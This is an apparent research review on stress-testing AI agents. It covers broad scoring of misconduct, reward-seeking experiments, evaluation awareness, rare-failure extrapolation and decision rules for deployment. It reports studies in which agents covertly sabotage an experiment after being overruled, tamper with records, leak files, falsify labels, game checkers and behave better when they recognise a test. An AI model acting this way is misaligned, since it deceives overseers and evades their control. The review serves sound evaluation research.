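Each of these tests includes a deliberate temptation. Sehwag and colleagues supplied a forbidden tool, Li and colleagues made the patient files editable, and Vaid used problems with a faulty test. A critic could say that these researchers still began by predicting specific failures, because they imagined the failure they would score, built a scenario where it could happen, and counted how often it did.

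Lynch and colleagues openly searched for failures. They thought of scenarios, ran them with an automated auditor, read the transcripts and kept the cases with compelling evidence of harm. They tuned many details of the scenarios to particular models, and they warn that a low failure rate for another model may only mean they did not find the version that would have made it fail.

Testers can rely less on the forecast by scoring a broad outcome, such as any breach of the agent's authority. In one of Lynch and colleagues' scenarios, an agent at an AI company has objected to a training experiment, its manager has overruled it, and it has access to the code. The researchers were most interested in covert sabotage, in which the agent changes the experiment and hides what it did. They ran 12 models 20 times each and found covert sabotage in 12 of the 240 runs, 11 of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They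 also counted about 90 interventions that the agent made without permission and then disclosed, such as putting the experiment on hold. If they had scored only covert sabotage, they would have missed most of the unauthorised conduct.

Another scenario shows that a broadly defined outcome can also miss misconduct. A founder who is closing a company has taken $35,000 from it, and asks the agent to send investors a misleading figure and tidy the records. GPT-5.5 tampered with the records in 13 of 20 runs. In a run the researchers describe separately, it passed information from the founder's files to a lawyer and warned the investors, although the founder had told it to stop. Counting only tampering would miss this leak. Counting only actions the user had not allowed would include the leak but might miss the tampering, because the founder asked for it. The score needs to cover both actions the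 user has not allowed and actions the user has no right to allow.

Li and colleagues used a score of roughly this kind. Four AI models read each run and rated any intentional breach of an ethical, legal or safety rule, whatever form it took. The breaches included deleting audit flags, creating dummy files to satisfy a checker and writing false statistical results into the code. In 96.5 percent of runs, at least three of the four models agreed on whether there had been a serious violation, though no human checked their ratings.

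Reading transcripts without looking for a particular failure can also reveal failures that nobody had predicted. Lynch and colleagues first noticed the false labels while reviewing transcripts from other audits, then designed the experiment that reversed the consequence.

Broad scoring therefore addresses the criticism well when it concerns how an agent misbehaves, but less well when it concerns whether the agent gets the chance to misbehave. The shop can partly address this by copying its real deployment, with the same files and permissions, instead of building a scene around one suspected failure. The opportunities for misconduct would then come from the deployment, including some the testers had not noticed.

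### Dispositions that need the right contrast

Adding pressure may not reveal a bad disposition that usually leads to good behaviour. During training, an automated process called a grader scores a model's outputs. A model that follows its developer's intentions and a model that follows the grader will act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developer intends. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

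They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other's, the preferences were reversed. Both copies then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could complete their coding task only by using it. The researchers measured

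gap = R(grader wants completion) − R(grader wants honesty)

where R is the share of runs in which the model broke its promise. They tested an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Grader wants completion | Grader wants honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

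The two conditions point to opposite conclusions about which version is more honest. With a grader that favors honesty, the late version kept its promise in 91 percent of runs and the early version in 76 percent, so a tester who saw only those results would judge the late version more honest.

Giving the grader and the leadership opposite preferences was important. In preliminary experiments, the documents described only one party's preference, and the models sometimes inferred that the other parties shared it. A model that adopted the grader's preference might then have been trying to please its users.

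Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models whose loyalties they knew. They trained three models, each to please either the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right loyalty in most tests, but the model trained to please users often still leaned slightly towards the grader. They also tested two models from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, whose training had taught them to cheat on coding tests. On a harmless choice of coding style, learning to cheat had increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

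The evidence for a trend during training comes from a single training run of one model that OpenAI did not release, mostly on short programming tasks. A small gap would also be hard to interpret, because the documents might have failed to change what the model believed. But the experiment is good evidence that a stress test can reveal a model's motives as well as its actions.

The experiment did need a forecast. The researchers already suspected that training teaches models to please their graders, and they would hardly have chosen this contrast otherwise. But they predicted a general motive rather than a particular harm such as a broken promise. The refund shop could try a simpler version by telling the agent in some runs that managers reward closed complaints, and in others that they reward accurate records. If the agent altered delivery dates only in the first case, the shop would learn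 that the agent's honesty depends on what it expects managers to reward. An agent may recognise a contrast in its instructions as a test more easily than one it absorbed in training, so finding no altered dates would be less reassuring.

### Hiding a failure for testers to find

A blind trial could show whether stress tests find misaligned conduct that the testers did not predict. One group would train a set of models, giving only some of them a bad disposition that appears under certain conditions. A second group would receive the models, a copy of a deployment and some broad classes of stressor, and would score any breach of the rules. A third group would have the same models and budget but would start by listing the failures it expected. Strong evidence that the method does not depend on predicting the failure would be if the second group found clearly more of the hidden dispositions than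 the third, with no more false alarms.

Højmark and colleagues came close to this when they tested models that Redwood Research had trained, but they already knew that those models cheated. They also warn that a disposition instilled by a little training may be shallower than one that develops naturally, which could make it easier or harder to find.

Real incidents would avoid that weakness. Anthropic rebuilt one of its 2026 cybersecurity incidents as a simulation and used it to test two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. But the people running such a test know what went wrong. A company could instead give outside testers the set-up as it stood before an incident it has not yet published, and see whether they find the misaligned conduct without being told what to look for.

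## Whether test results hold after deployment

Test results are less likely to hold after deployment for an AI agent than for a reservoir. A reservoir performs the same whether or not it is being tested, and silt and new operating rules change it slowly, so last year's stress test is still a fair guide to how it will perform in a drought this year. An AI agent may recognise a test and behave differently in it, and its operator can replace the model overnight. The agent may also handle a million cases after being tested on only a few thousand, which gives rare failures many more chances to occur.

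### How often models recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell when someone is testing it. The simplest way to measure it is to ask the model. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models records of tests and of real use, and asked which were which. They measured the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use, so guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of three commercial families the newest model scored highest. Li and colleagues treat these scores as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so without being asked. This assumes that the model answers honestly.

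Researchers can also count how often a model mentions a test in its written reasoning. This count is a lower bound on how often the model recognises a test, since it can do so without writing it down. Anthropic reports that awareness in Claude Mythos 5 was "not always verbalized". To detect unstated awareness, researchers look at a model's internal activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found a signal that separated test prompts from real ones in all six models it examined. A shop that rents a commercial model has no access to its activations and often can't see its full reasoning.

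OpenAI has published rates for both tests and ordinary work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports them for GPT-5.2, and the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports them for GPT-6 Astra.

| Model and measure | In tests | In ordinary work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked | 98.9–100% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2, in its reasoning | 26.8% in tests for scheming | 0.018% |
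| GPT-6 Astra, in its reasoning | 50.6% in Apollo Research's tests at maximum effort | 9.6% in simulated coding work |

GPT-5.2 recognised the tests largely by their format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py, so a more realistic test would presumably be harder to spot. Apollo, an outside evaluator, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because the model was highly aware of being tested and the testing period was short.

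cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes Anthropic's newest figure from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of audit transcripts, there were signs inside the model that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how those choices differed from what the model would otherwise have done, which an assessor needs to know.

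### Whether awareness changes conduct

The best way to find out whether test results hold after deployment is to vary whether a model thinks it is being tested and see how its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (November 2026), peralice gave models a coding task with an opportunity to cheat, and in some runs added a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of runs without the line and 7 percent with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, went only from 57 to 53 percent. The result comes from one environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative, but the difference between the two successive versions is large.

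Other researchers suppress the model's internal awareness that it is being tested. An Anthropic system card quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* reports that inhibiting one internal representation of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour. But *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that similar suppression did not increase self-preservation in either of the two models it tried. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues, which found that when reasoning models stated that they were being tested, this had little effect on their behaviour.

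Correlations are less reliable than these experiments. *Apollo's GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI's system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often in runs where it mentioned a test, but attributes this to differences between test environments. Within a single environment, there was no consistent link, so the overall correlation doesn't show that GPT-5 was behaving well for the testers.

A model's behavior can also depend on the purpose its reasoning assigns to a test. Zhuang and Aranguri (2026), in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, studied an open model, Qwen3-32B, on requests it might be expected to refuse. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when it treated the request as a test of its limits. Inserting such reasoning by hand shifted compliance in the predicted direction in 10 of 11 cases. An average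 rate of test awareness combines these two opposite effects.

An agent that recognises a test can look more dangerous than it is. The UK's AI Security Institute gave GPT-6 Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks in a simulated setting, and the model sometimes attacked outside software projects. It often considered that the setting might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly recognised a simulation, the test would overstate the danger. However, according to OpenAI's system card, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before going beyond what they were allowed to do. A model that attacks only when it believes its setting is simulated might therefore still attack real systems.

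The evidence therefore suggests that an agent's awareness of being tested can hide misconduct but does not always do so. The effect depends on the model and the task, so an assessor has to measure it for the agent in question. The refund shop could do this with little effort by telling the agent in a random half of runs that it is in a test. Telling it that it is in real use may work less well. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a marker whenever it detected a test. Telling the model that the scenario was not an evaluation nearly eliminated the marker, but telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because developers also run tests on deployed models.

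### How awareness flattens the map

Suppose the refund agent closes some complaints without answering them, and does so more often as its daily target rises. The shop's limit is 5 in 1,000. Suppose also that the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises a share a of the test cases, then

measured rate = (1 − a) × true rate

Extreme targets look artificial, so a may rise with the stress. The figures below are invented.

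| Daily target | True rate per 1,000 | Share recognised as tests | Measured rate per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 complaints | 2 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 150 | 8 | 80% | 1.6 |
| 200 | 20 | 95% | 1.0 |
| 250 | 40 | 99% | 0.4 |

The agent breaks the limit at every target from 150 upwards, but the tester measures an almost flat surface, well within the limit, that even improves at the highest stress. In principle, dividing each measured rate by 1 − a would recover the true rate. In practice, a tester who estimated the last share at 98 percent instead of 99 would get a rate of 20 in 1,000 instead of 40. The correction also fails if the agent behaves only somewhat better when it recognises a test.

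If an agent notices that it is being tested, the results for misconduct are less likely to hold after deployment than the results for mistakes. The agent can refrain from cheating, but noticing the test doesn't help it work out which of two orders an ambiguous message refers to. It might take more care, though, so noticing probably has some effect on mistakes too.

A falling rate of misconduct from one version to the next is also ambiguous. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR wrote that it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks ordinary tests before release cannot resolve whether they have, because that requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

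### When the system changes

A new model, prompt, tool or permission creates a system that nobody has tested. Pan and colleagues suggest that the operator retest the affected parts, but it is hard to know which those are.

Changing the model can greatly change behavior. In a simulated research task run by Apollo, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data labels in 36 of 100 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. Changing a few words in the instructions can matter almost as much. In the UK institute's cybersecurity tasks, Astra attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out.

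The effect of one change can also depend on another, so testing a model and a prompt separately doesn't show how they will work together. OpenAI tested agents in realistic workplaces with and without a policy that told them when to ask the user for approval. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 percent. The same proportional reduction would have lowered GPT-6 Astra's rate from 3.4 to about 1.4 percent, but the rate fell only to 3.0 percent.

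Results from real use changed less between versions. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, from disallowed content to lying about tools. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5. Assuming that every rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the researchers' forecasting method.

The two sets of results are compatible. Developers build their hardest tests around situations where existing models fail, so a new model has much more room to improve on those tests than in ordinary conversations. The new model may also fail where the old one did well, and a test built from old failures would not include those cases. Some old results may still hold for the new model, but the shop can't tell in advance which ones.

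Rates can also change without a new model version. For a typical category, Williams and colleagues found that rates varied more during a single model's deployment than between successive models. They caution that changes to the system prompt during deployment may explain some of this variation. Test results should therefore expire after a set period, as well as when the model version changes.

Retesting can take fewer runs than making the first map. Suppose the shop has already made 3,000 runs in each of the 16 cells of its fractional design. If the failure rate in a cell rises from 1 to 3 percent with a new model, about 400 new runs in that cell give roughly an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. Retesting all 16 cells would take 6,400 runs instead of 48,000. That is enough to find large changes in the map, but not to show that the new agent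 meets a limit of one failure in 1,000.

### Failures too rare for a test

The Boston study simulated 50,000 years for reservoirs that planners assess over 50, but agents in real use soon complete more runs than testers can. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 runs has a 90 percent chance of being absent from 10,000 test runs, yet the shop should expect it ten times in a million refunds. The 3/n bound holds here, but 10,000 clean runs rule out only rates above 3 in 10,000. In a real case, Astra's falsified labels occurred at a rate of 17 in 10,000, so a test of 100 runs, the number Apollo reports for the older model, would have had an 84 percent chance of missing them.

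Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict such failures from a test in which none occurs. A single run of a request gives only a yes or no. But a request that has never caused a failure may still have some chance of causing one, and testers can estimate this chance by running the request many times or by reading the probabilities the model assigns to particular outputs. Jones and colleagues call it the request's elicitation probability, p. If a deployment receives n requests, the chance of at least one failure is

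1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Most of this risk often comes from the few requests with the highest p, so the task is to predict how high p gets as the number of requests grows. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use for record floods, gives a formula for the tail of many distributions. Jones and colleagues convert each p to a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above ψ falls in a straight line:

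ln(share above ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative

They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. To find the score that only one request in n exceeds, they set the share to 1/n, which gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b) ÷ a

As an invented example, suppose the riskiest 1 percent of requests to the refund agent each have a p of at least 0.01 percent, and the riskiest 0.1 percent each have a p of at least 0.1 percent. Then −log₁₀ p at the cutoff falls from 4 to 3, which is three quarters of its previous value. If the straight line holds, every further tenfold increase in requests multiplies −log₁₀ p by three quarters.

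| Requests | −log₁₀ p for the riskiest request | Its chance of failure, p |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 1.69 | 2.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.27 | 5.4% |

In a test of 1,000 requests, even the riskiest would fail only once in 1,000 tries, so the tester would probably see no failures. Among a million requests, the tester should expect one that fails about once in 18 tries.

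### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues first tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances, using Claude models from 2024. When they used a test of 900 requests to predict the probability for the riskiest of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, some as small as 100 requests, the share was 72 percent. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the requests instead of the riskiest ones, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the first method.

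The researchers also forecast how likely a model was to make misaligned choices. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave it different jobs and personalities, then asked it two-option questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a misaligned choice under any prompt were off by 5 percentage points on average. The error was 14 points in the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the test had made the model choose the misaligned option. An agent that works over many steps has far more than two options, so these results may not apply to it.

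Jones and colleagues extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, and they drew the test and the "deployment" from the same set of requests. Their method accounts for a larger number of requests but not for different kinds, such as those of a fraudster who learns from each refusal. It also can't correct for an agent that recognises the test, because the p measured for every request will be wrong.

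The method also requires the tester to define the behaviour before estimating its probability, which is another drawback for an assessor who wants to avoid predicting failures. A broad definition, such as any payment that breaks the refund policy, would rely less on prediction, but one straight line may not fit several unrelated failures.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses fewer runs than earlier work to estimate the probability of a harmful answer to a single request. Its method alters a model's activations to create an unsafe version, samples from that version, and weights each output by how much less likely the original model is to produce it. For example, if the unsafe version produces a harmful answer once in ten runs and the original once in 100,000, each harmful answer counts as 1/10,000 of a failure. A hundred runs of the unsafe version would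 then produce about ten harmful answers, enough for a usable estimate. The original model would need around a million runs to produce as many. The tester needs access to the model's internals, and the method works poorly if the unsafe version fails in different ways from the original.

### Tests built from real use

Williams and colleagues address all three threats at once by replaying real conversations. They take a conversation with the current model, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and let the new model write the next reply. Another model checks the reply for misbehaviour. They tried this on four releases in the GPT-5 series with about 1.3 million conversations, and compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates seen after release.

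The researchers fixed their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at the field data. Replay could be compared with OpenAI's set of deliberately difficult prompts on 13 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half. Replay predicted the direction of change correctly for 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so for 7. Most of replay's predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the real ones. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

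To find the cause of that miss, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which separated the effect of new requests from the effect of an imperfect copy of the production system. Imperfections in the copy caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A shop that tests its agent in a copy of its software should therefore first check that its current agent behaves the same way in the copy as in real use.

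Replay also makes models less likely to recognize a test. When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.1 percent of replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4 percent for real ones. Realistic replay is harder for agents, because the tester has to invent what each tool would have returned. One simulator for coding tools had access to the original records and code. A model asked to pick the real run chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. For GPT-6 Astra, the figure was 42.6 percent, and Astra mentioned a test in 9.6 percent of simulated runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

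OpenAI used those runs to compare the two models' conduct on 54,218 coding tasks. Astra had 34 serious violations, 53 percent fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol's 73. The reduction was 57 percent when the researchers left out tasks in which either model had mentioned being tested, so those tasks do not explain the improvement. It could still be explained by the models recognizing tests without saying so.

Outsiders have less data to work with. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and predicted ChatGPT's real rates of misbehaviour to within a factor of about three on average. But the errors were about 37 times as large for the six kinds of misbehaviour most relevant to agents as for the rest. A company that deploys an agent has better data in its own logs.

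Deployment logs can show how often each situation occurs in real use, which a stress test does not measure. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79 percent rely mainly on the share of tests passed or failed, which depends on the tests the designers included. When they weighted failure rates by how common each situation is in real use, systems with similar scores differed about tenfold in implied risk.

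But replay shows only how the agent behaves under conditions that have already occurred. If the shop's database has never lagged by 12 hours, replaying old conversations won't show how the agent handles such a lag. A million conversations also probably won't include a failure that occurs once in ten million. The shop could combine replay with stress testing by replaying last month's complaints to estimate ordinary failure rates, then replaying them with a long artificial lag.

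### Comparing the map with the field

Assessments that start from named failures face the same threats, and Anthropic's August report listed evaluation awareness among its own weak points. A list of failures remains usable when the model changes, since any agent might make the same payment twice, but the evidence on each failure goes out of date, as a response surface does. Stress test results also go out of date, though the classes of stressor remain usable. For rare failures, a list still has the advantage that assessors can test each step towards harm separately.

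The shop could check its map by recording the predicted failure rate for each cell before release, then comparing it with the rate observed when those conditions occur. Suppose the map predicts 30 wrong payments per 1,000 refunds when the lag is long and the message ambiguous, and the shop later handles 2,000 such refunds. If the map is right, the shop should see between about 45 and 75 wrong payments. Williams and colleagues made this kind of comparison for overall rates but not for different levels of stress.

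A fair trial would cover several deployments, with at least one change of model in each. Human reviewers would check a random sample of real cases, because a monitor that misses misconduct in testing will probably miss it in the field too. If the cells that failed in testing also failed most often in use, and still did after the change of model, the map would be a sound basis for decisions even if its exact rates were wrong. If the agent did worse in the field than in testing, mainly through misconduct rather than ordinary mistakes, the likely explanation would be that it had been aware of being tested.

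## Whether a deployment can be approved without probabilities

A map of an agent's vulnerabilities shows where the agent falls below the threshold, but a shop deciding whether to deploy it also has to weigh those failures against what the agent earns the rest of the time. Decision theorists have several rules for making this choice, some of which use no probabilities.

### Four rules for one choice

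Suppose that, after testing, the refund shop still has three kinds of day to consider. On a calm day, nothing goes wrong. On a day with tool faults, payments time out or records arrive late. On a day with conflicting instructions, the agent has a target for closed complaints that it can't reach without breaking the refund policy. The shop can let the agent act alone or have staff approve its refunds. The table gives invented figures for the shop's daily earnings in dollars.

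| Plan | Calm | Tool faults | Conflicting instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 100 | 70 | −60 |
| Human approval | 70 | 60 | 40 |

The most cautious rule is to choose the plan with the best worst case. At worst, the agent acting alone loses $60 and the supervised agent earns $40, so the shop chooses human approval.

Another rule is to choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where

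regret = earnings of the best plan in that condition − earnings of the chosen plan

Acting alone is the best plan on the first two kinds of day, so its regret is 0 on those and 100 on the third. The regrets for human approval are 30, 10 and 0. The largest regret is 30 for human approval and 100 for acting alone, so the shop again chooses human approval.

Satisficing means choosing the plan that gives an acceptable result in the most conditions. The answer depends on what the shop counts as acceptable.

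| Lowest acceptable earnings | Agent acts alone | Human approval | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 2 of 3 conditions | 3 of 3 | Human approval |
| $50 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 | Tie |
| $65 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | Agent acts alone |

The shop can set the threshold without a forecast. It should do so before the tests, because a manager who has already seen the earnings table could pick whichever threshold gives the answer they want.

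Expected value is the only one of the four rules that asks for probabilities. Let p be the probability of conflicting instructions, and suppose the other two conditions are equally likely. The average earnings are

acting alone: 85(1 − p) − 60p = 85 − 145p

human approval: 65(1 − p) + 40p = 65 − 25p

The two are equal when p is 1/6, and acting alone is better only if p is lower. This is the last step of decision scaling, in which the forecast only has to show whether p is above or below a threshold. If the other two conditions aren't equally likely, the threshold can range from 1/11, when all the other days have tool faults, to 3/13, when all of them are calm. An estimate below 9 percent or above 23 percent is therefore enough to decide, whatever the mix of other days.

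Such a forecast can be cheap. If conflicts arise independently from day to day, 17 days in a row without one would give 95 percent confidence that p is below 1/6, because (5/6)¹⁷ is about 0.045. Using human approval during those days would cost the shop about $340 in lost earnings.

### How much the choice of rule matters

Water planners have compared such rules on real systems. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (Herman, Reed and colleagues, 2015) studied urban water supply in the Research Triangle region of North Carolina and found that the way an analyst generates plans, samples futures and measures robustness can lead to substantially different choices.

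The region's utilities required reliability above 99 percent, water restrictions in fewer than 20 percent of years, and worst-case costs below 5 percent. Reed and Herman (2016) report in *Problem framing challenges for water systems planning under change* that only a satisficing measure combining all three led to a plan that met them. This result is partly built in, since the measure counts the futures in which a plan meets those requirements. The more useful finding is that the other measures led to plans that did not meet them. A utility that asked for "the most robust plan" without stating its requirements could have ended up with one it would have rejected.

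In *Robustness Metrics*, McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018) measured how often different rules agree. They used the water supply of Adelaide in Australia, the operation of Lake Como in Italy, and flood protection on the Waas, a hypothetical river modelled on part of the Rhine delta. The table gives the share of all pairs of plans that two rules ranked the same way. "Equal weights" means expected value with the same probability for every future.

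| Rules compared | Adelaide supply | Como floods | Como irrigation | Waas flood damage | Waas casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best worst case and smallest maximum regret | 46% | 98% | 90% | 98% | 89% |
| Best worst case and equal weights | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Smallest maximum regret and equal weights | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |

Most of these figures are high, so the choice of rule often matters less than you would expect from the arguments about it. Adelaide is the exception because many of its 72 plans had a reliability of zero in the worst future, so the best-worst-case rule ranked them as equal, while the other rules could still separate them. Even two rules that agree on most pairs can rank different plans first, and a utility will build only the first-ranked plan.

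The comparison left out satisficing, but McPhail and colleagues recommend it for hard requirements, such as a city not running out of water. They recommend regret for planners who worry about spending too much on infrastructure they turn out not to need. McPhail and colleagues would also give more weight to extreme conditions when the consequences of failure are worse. A shop could follow this advice by using satisficing for altered records and expected value for the cost of staff time.

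### Whether satisficing relies on hidden probabilities

In *What Makes A Good Decision?*, Schwartz, Ben-Haim and colleagues (2011) defend satisficing as a standard of rational choice when nobody can meaningfully state probabilities. Under this standard, the shop would decide what outcome is good enough, then choose the plan that produces it under the widest set of circumstances. They argue that trying to maximise expected value in such a situation may be self-deception.

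The difficulty is in the word "widest". Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, two philosophers examining the version of satisficing used in robust decision making (RDM), ask how anyone can compare the size of two sets of circumstances without a probability. If there are n conditions, and s is 1 where a plan is acceptable and 0 where it isn't, the satisficing score is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) ÷ n

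This is also the expected value of s when every condition has a probability of 1/n. An influential 1972 paper on robustness in operations research acknowledged this equivalence. A shop that counts conditions instead of estimating how often instructions conflict is in effect assuming that they conflict one day in three.

The hidden estimate can decide which plan wins. RDM analysts often call a plan acceptable if its regret is small, so suppose the shop accepts any regret up to $20. Acting alone meets that limit on calm days and days with tool faults, and human approval meets it on days with tool faults and days with conflicting instructions, so they tie at two out of three. If a tester splits conflicting instructions into two kinds, such as conflicts over targets and conflicts over deadlines, human approval wins by three to two. If the tester instead splits calm days into weekdays and weekends,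 acting alone wins, even though the agent and its earnings haven't changed.

Mogensen and Thorstad develop an answer on behalf of defenders. The shop can collect all the probability estimates that its evidence allows and count how many of them make a plan's average earnings acceptable, instead of counting conditions. A critic will reply that the same problem now arises for the estimates. If the shop gives half its weight to an estimate of 10 percent and half to one of 30 percent, it has an overall probability of 20 percent and could have calculated the expected value.

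The critic's reply assumes that one of the estimates is the right one. Some philosophers deny this, holding that when evidence is incomplete, a rational person's opinion should be equally incomplete, and that the whole range of estimates represents it. On this view no single estimate is a candidate for the truth, so a measure of how many estimates favour a plan isn't a probability. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is. They point out that researchers in the field often call the probabilities "unknown", which suggests that there is a correct one. Anyone who counts conditions also can't give this answer, since exactly one of the conditions will turn out to be the real one. Counting conditions is the more common practice in RDM, so the objection is serious.

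Hidden weights affect the decision only when each plan passes in some condition where the other fails, as in the example with regret. At a threshold of $65, acting alone passes on calm days and days with tool faults, while human approval passes only on calm days, so acting alone scores at least as well under any probabilities. At a threshold of $0, human approval scores at least as well for the same reason. Before counting anything, the assessor can check whether one plan passes everywhere the other does.

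A range of estimates can settle a choice in a similar way. Suppose everyone at the shop agrees that p is between 0 and 50 percent and that averaging $50 a day is enough. Human approval meets that target for any p up to 60 percent, while acting alone meets it only up to 24 percent. Human approval is therefore acceptable under every estimate in the agreed range, and nobody has to decide which estimates deserve more weight.

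RDM's developers have also said that the method doesn't determine the best strategy and only reduces a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to consider. This fairly describes how they use it. But analysts have to choose which trade-offs to show, and Mogensen and Thorstad reply that this choice requires some view of what makes a decision good.

### Why settle for good enough

Even if counting is legitimate, the shop could count the estimates under which a plan is the best available instead of those under which it is acceptable. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the two approaches to voting systems, with each probability estimate as a voter. Counting first places resembles an ordinary election, in which each voter backs one candidate, while satisficing resembles approval voting, in which voters back every candidate they find acceptable.

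In the ordinary election, similar options can split the vote. Suppose human approval is the better plan under 60 percent of the estimates and acting alone is better under 40 percent. If the shop lists two versions of human approval, one for refunds above $20 and one for refunds above $30, each might come first under 30 percent of the estimates. Acting alone would then win with 40 percent, although human approval is still better under 60 percent. With satisficing, both versions can count as good enough under the same estimate, so listing them separately need not split the vote. Vote splitting matters even more for plans than for elections, because an analyst can divide one plan into as many versions as they like.

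However, the advantage depends on a fixed threshold, and regret isn't fixed, because it depends on which other plans are on the list. Suppose someone at the shop proposes removing all checks, which would earn $200 on a calm day and $50 on a day with tool faults but lose $500 when instructions conflict. The maximum regrets become:

| Plan | Calm | Tool faults | Conflicting instructions | Maximum regret |
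|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Human approval | 130 | 10 | 0 | 130 |
| No checks | 0 | 20 | 540 | 540 |

The shop would now let the agent act alone, whereas before it would have chosen human approval. The only change is the addition of a reckless proposal that the shop does not intend to adopt. The worst-case, fixed-threshold and expected-value rules would still rank the original two plans as before.

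RAND's researchers prefer regret because decision makers want to avoid choices that look foolish afterwards. A manager who has to explain a decision has reason to worry about that, but it is a poor reason to let a rejected plan determine the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad likewise recommend a fixed threshold. They concede that other voting systems, with no threshold, might do better still, so their argument supports satisficing over only one of its rivals.

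Experience could eventually help a company choose between decision rules. Mogensen and Thorstad note that nobody can yet see whether satisficing leads to good results for policies meant to last a century. But a shop knows within weeks how a refund agent has done, so a company with many agents could apply each rule to its past deployments and compare how much the company would have earned under each.

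### Who drew up the table

All four rules start from a finished table of plans, conditions and results. Helgeson (2018), in *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty*, argues that philosophers have concentrated on how to choose from the table and neglected how to draw it up, which accounts for more of the difficulty as uncertainty deepens. On this view, decision scaling and RDM mainly help people draw up the table, so their lack of an agreed rule for choosing is less of a fault.

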